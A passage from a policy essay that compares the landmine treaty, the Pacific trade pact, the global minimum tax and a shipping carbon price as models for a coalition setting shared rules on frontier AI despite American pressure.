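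Washington might propose a similar bargain on AI, in which European and Asian regulators would treat any lab that followed American rules as complying with theirs. This would be reasonable if American law required outside tests. Because it currently doesn't, the bargain would mainly exempt the most important labs and leave Mistral and Cohere with stricter duties than OpenAI.

### The landmine treaty

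The 1997 landmine treaty relied on norms and could not punish governments that stayed out. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. He worked with a coalition of campaign groups and avoided the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a text. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea, the negotiators refused and the Americans left. In December 1997, 122 governments signed, and the United States did not threaten them with tariffs or sanctions.

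The members have done most of what they promised and have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, then rose to over 6,000 in 2024 as wars spread in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

Some governments that refused to sign the treaty also became more restrained. The United States, which had been one of the world's larger exporters of anti-personnel mines, stopped producing them in 1997. In the 25 years after the signing, its only recorded use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty does not fully explain this change, because Congress had banned exports in 1992 and the American military had other weapons that could serve much of the same purpose. Some companies also gave up mine work before there was a treaty and without a law requiring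 it. Human Rights Watch identified 47 American firms that had helped to make mines or their components, and by April 1997 it had persuaded 17 of them, including Motorola, to stop.

But the norm had little effect on governments that thought they needed mines. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, a treaty member, to slow the Russian advance. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026 and reduced the membership to 161. Finland had finished destroying about a million mines only a decade earlier. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension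 or let a country at war complete a withdrawal.

### The Pacific trade pact

The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with 11 other countries in February 2016, but Trump withdrew from it in January 2017, in his first week in office. Japan led the effort to save it. The remaining countries suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had demanded to protect drug patents and copyright, and kept almost everything else. They signed the revised pact in March 2018, and it took effect that December.

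The Trans-Pacific Partnership worked without the United States because the remaining members still found it worthwhile to cut tariffs on one another's goods. *Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific* (Petri, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the agreement would raise world income by $147 billion a year without the United States, compared with $492 billion with it. It also estimated that the United States would lose about $2 billion a year by staying out, instead of gaining $131 billion. The United States had no objection to other countries trading freely among themselves, so it did not punish them for going ahead.

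In 2019 Japan charged a tariff of 38.5% on American beef but only 26.6% on beef from Australia and Canada, which were fellow members of the CPTPP trade pact. Trump negotiated a separate agreement with Japan that gave American beef the lower rate from January 2020. Exclusion from the pact had brought the United States back to negotiations, but it did not rejoin or accept the pact's rules on labour and the environment. It could also threaten Japan with a tariff on cars.

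Britain joined the pact in December 2024, bringing it to 12 members that together produced about 15% of world GDP. In November 2025 the members agreed to open membership talks with Uruguay and held their first formal trade dialogue with the EU. The United States was still outside the pact in 2026. The pact shows that middle powers can run a demanding agreement for years without American help, but it was never meant to control American companies.

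The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) could hinder an AI coalition. One article forbids members to demand the source code of mass-market software from another member's companies as a condition of sale. American labs cannot rely on it directly because the United States is not a member, but Cohere, a Canadian company, might cite it if Japan asked for its code. The article would not prevent a test that sends questions to a model and records the answers.

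### What separated the results

These four cases suggest which features would help an AI rule survive, but they differ in too many ways to prove what made any of them succeed.

| Case | How members reach companies | What members gain without the United States | Military stakes | American threats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping carbon price | Inspections in port | Slower climate change, shared with everyone | Low | Sanctions, port fees and visa bans before a single vote | Not adopted; weaker text under negotiation |
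| Minimum tax | Local tax offices | Immediate revenue | None | Extra tax on foreign investors | In force; American groups partly exempt |
| Landmine treaty | They mostly do not; the treaty binds governments | Fewer casualties on their own land | High | None of note | Most members complied; five left over Russia |
| Pacific trade pact | Customs offices | Lower tariffs | None | None over the pact itself | In force and growing |
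| Shared rules on frontier AI | Local sales, but not training abroad | Safety, shared with everyone | High | Tariffs; possible loss of models | No shared binding rule yet |

The minimum tax is the best guide to how far a coalition can reach. Members kept the right to tax what American companies earn within members' borders, but gave up the right to tax what those companies earn elsewhere. Setting conditions for selling a model in Germany is like taxing local earnings, while restricting what Anthropic may do with an unreleased model in San Francisco is like the taxation that members gave up. However, collecting tax is simpler than making a model safe. Ireland achieves its aim once it receives the money, but a regulator may not achieve its aim if it obtains only a filter that applies in its own country.

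A coalition is also easier to hold together if each member gains something immediately and can keep it. Ireland does not want to drop the minimum tax now that it brings in billions, and a Pacific country that left the trade pact would lose its lower tariffs. Shipping was the opposite case, because sustainable methanol cost nearly four times as much as ordinary fuel oil for the same energy in September 2025, and every country would share the climate benefit whether or not it had paid. Testing frontier models has the same weakness, so the trade-club idea relies on a levy and on benefits reserved for members.

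An AI coalition could copy the minimum tax's backstop. On the rough estimate used earlier, Canada would collect about $77 million a year from Anthropic under a 10% levy on untested models. If Canada dropped the levy, the other members could charge Anthropic that $77 million on top of what it already owed them. Anthropic would then gain nothing from persuading Canada to leave, and Canada would only lose revenue. But members would have to charge a company for sales in another country, which the United States made them stop doing with the minimum tax. A coalition would need to be much more confident of withstanding retaliation before it tried this.

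Military interests make the outlook for an AI coalition worse. The landmine treaty restrained governments while they felt safe, but several left when they felt threatened. Members of an AI coalition would not have to give up a weapon of their own, so their armed forces would have less reason to object than Finland's did. But they may want American models for cyber defence or intelligence, and armed forces that expect to need such a model soon will oppose anything that might delay it. The United States also has far more reason to resist limits on frontier AI than it had to resist a ban on landmines, because it had substitutes for them. Exempting military use, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does, would reduce this opposition. But it would do less to address worries about loss of control, because a lab may train the same model for military and civilian use.

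The shipping vote also shows that a coalition is easier to break when it must decide everything in one place on one day. American officials knew when the vote would be and who would cast it, and they only had to get enough governments to ask for a delay. By contrast, dozens of parliaments had already put the minimum tax into national law by 2025, so Washington bargained for an exemption instead of trying to get each law repealed. Countries regulating AI should probably pass matching national laws, each in its own time, and leave any treaty for later. The disadvantage is that the first country to act would face American pressure alone, and if the coalition had only six or so members, Washington could give each one a good deal of attention.

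### A product that the members want and cannot make

The comparison with frontier AI fails because the United States can punish a coalition's members by withholding the product they are trying to regulate, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. It could not do this in the earlier cases. A port that turns away a dirty ship still gets its goods, because another ship will bring them. Governments that banned landmines wanted to be rid of them. The countries in the Pacific pact already made most of the things they agreed to trade.

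Ireland comes closest to being an exception. About ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax, so it depends heavily on American multinationals, and it could not have created an Apple or a Pfizer itself. For years it resisted a 15% minimum corporate tax rate because it feared that these companies would leave. It gave way in October 2021, when so many other countries had agreed to the same minimum that the companies would have had little to gain by moving. A lab that faced the same safety test in Seoul, London and Brussels would likewise have nowhere better to take its business except the United States.

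But Apple could not have moved its factories, staff and patents out of Ireland within days, whereas a lab can switch off a country's access within hours and keep its model and most of its customers. Washington also never tried to order American companies out of Ireland, which would have hurt those companies far more than the tax did. The most useful lesson from Ireland may therefore be its timing. The government accepted the higher rate only after a common rule had removed the main reason for companies to leave. A country that depends on American models would want similar protection, from other members or from a second supplier, before it risked losing them.
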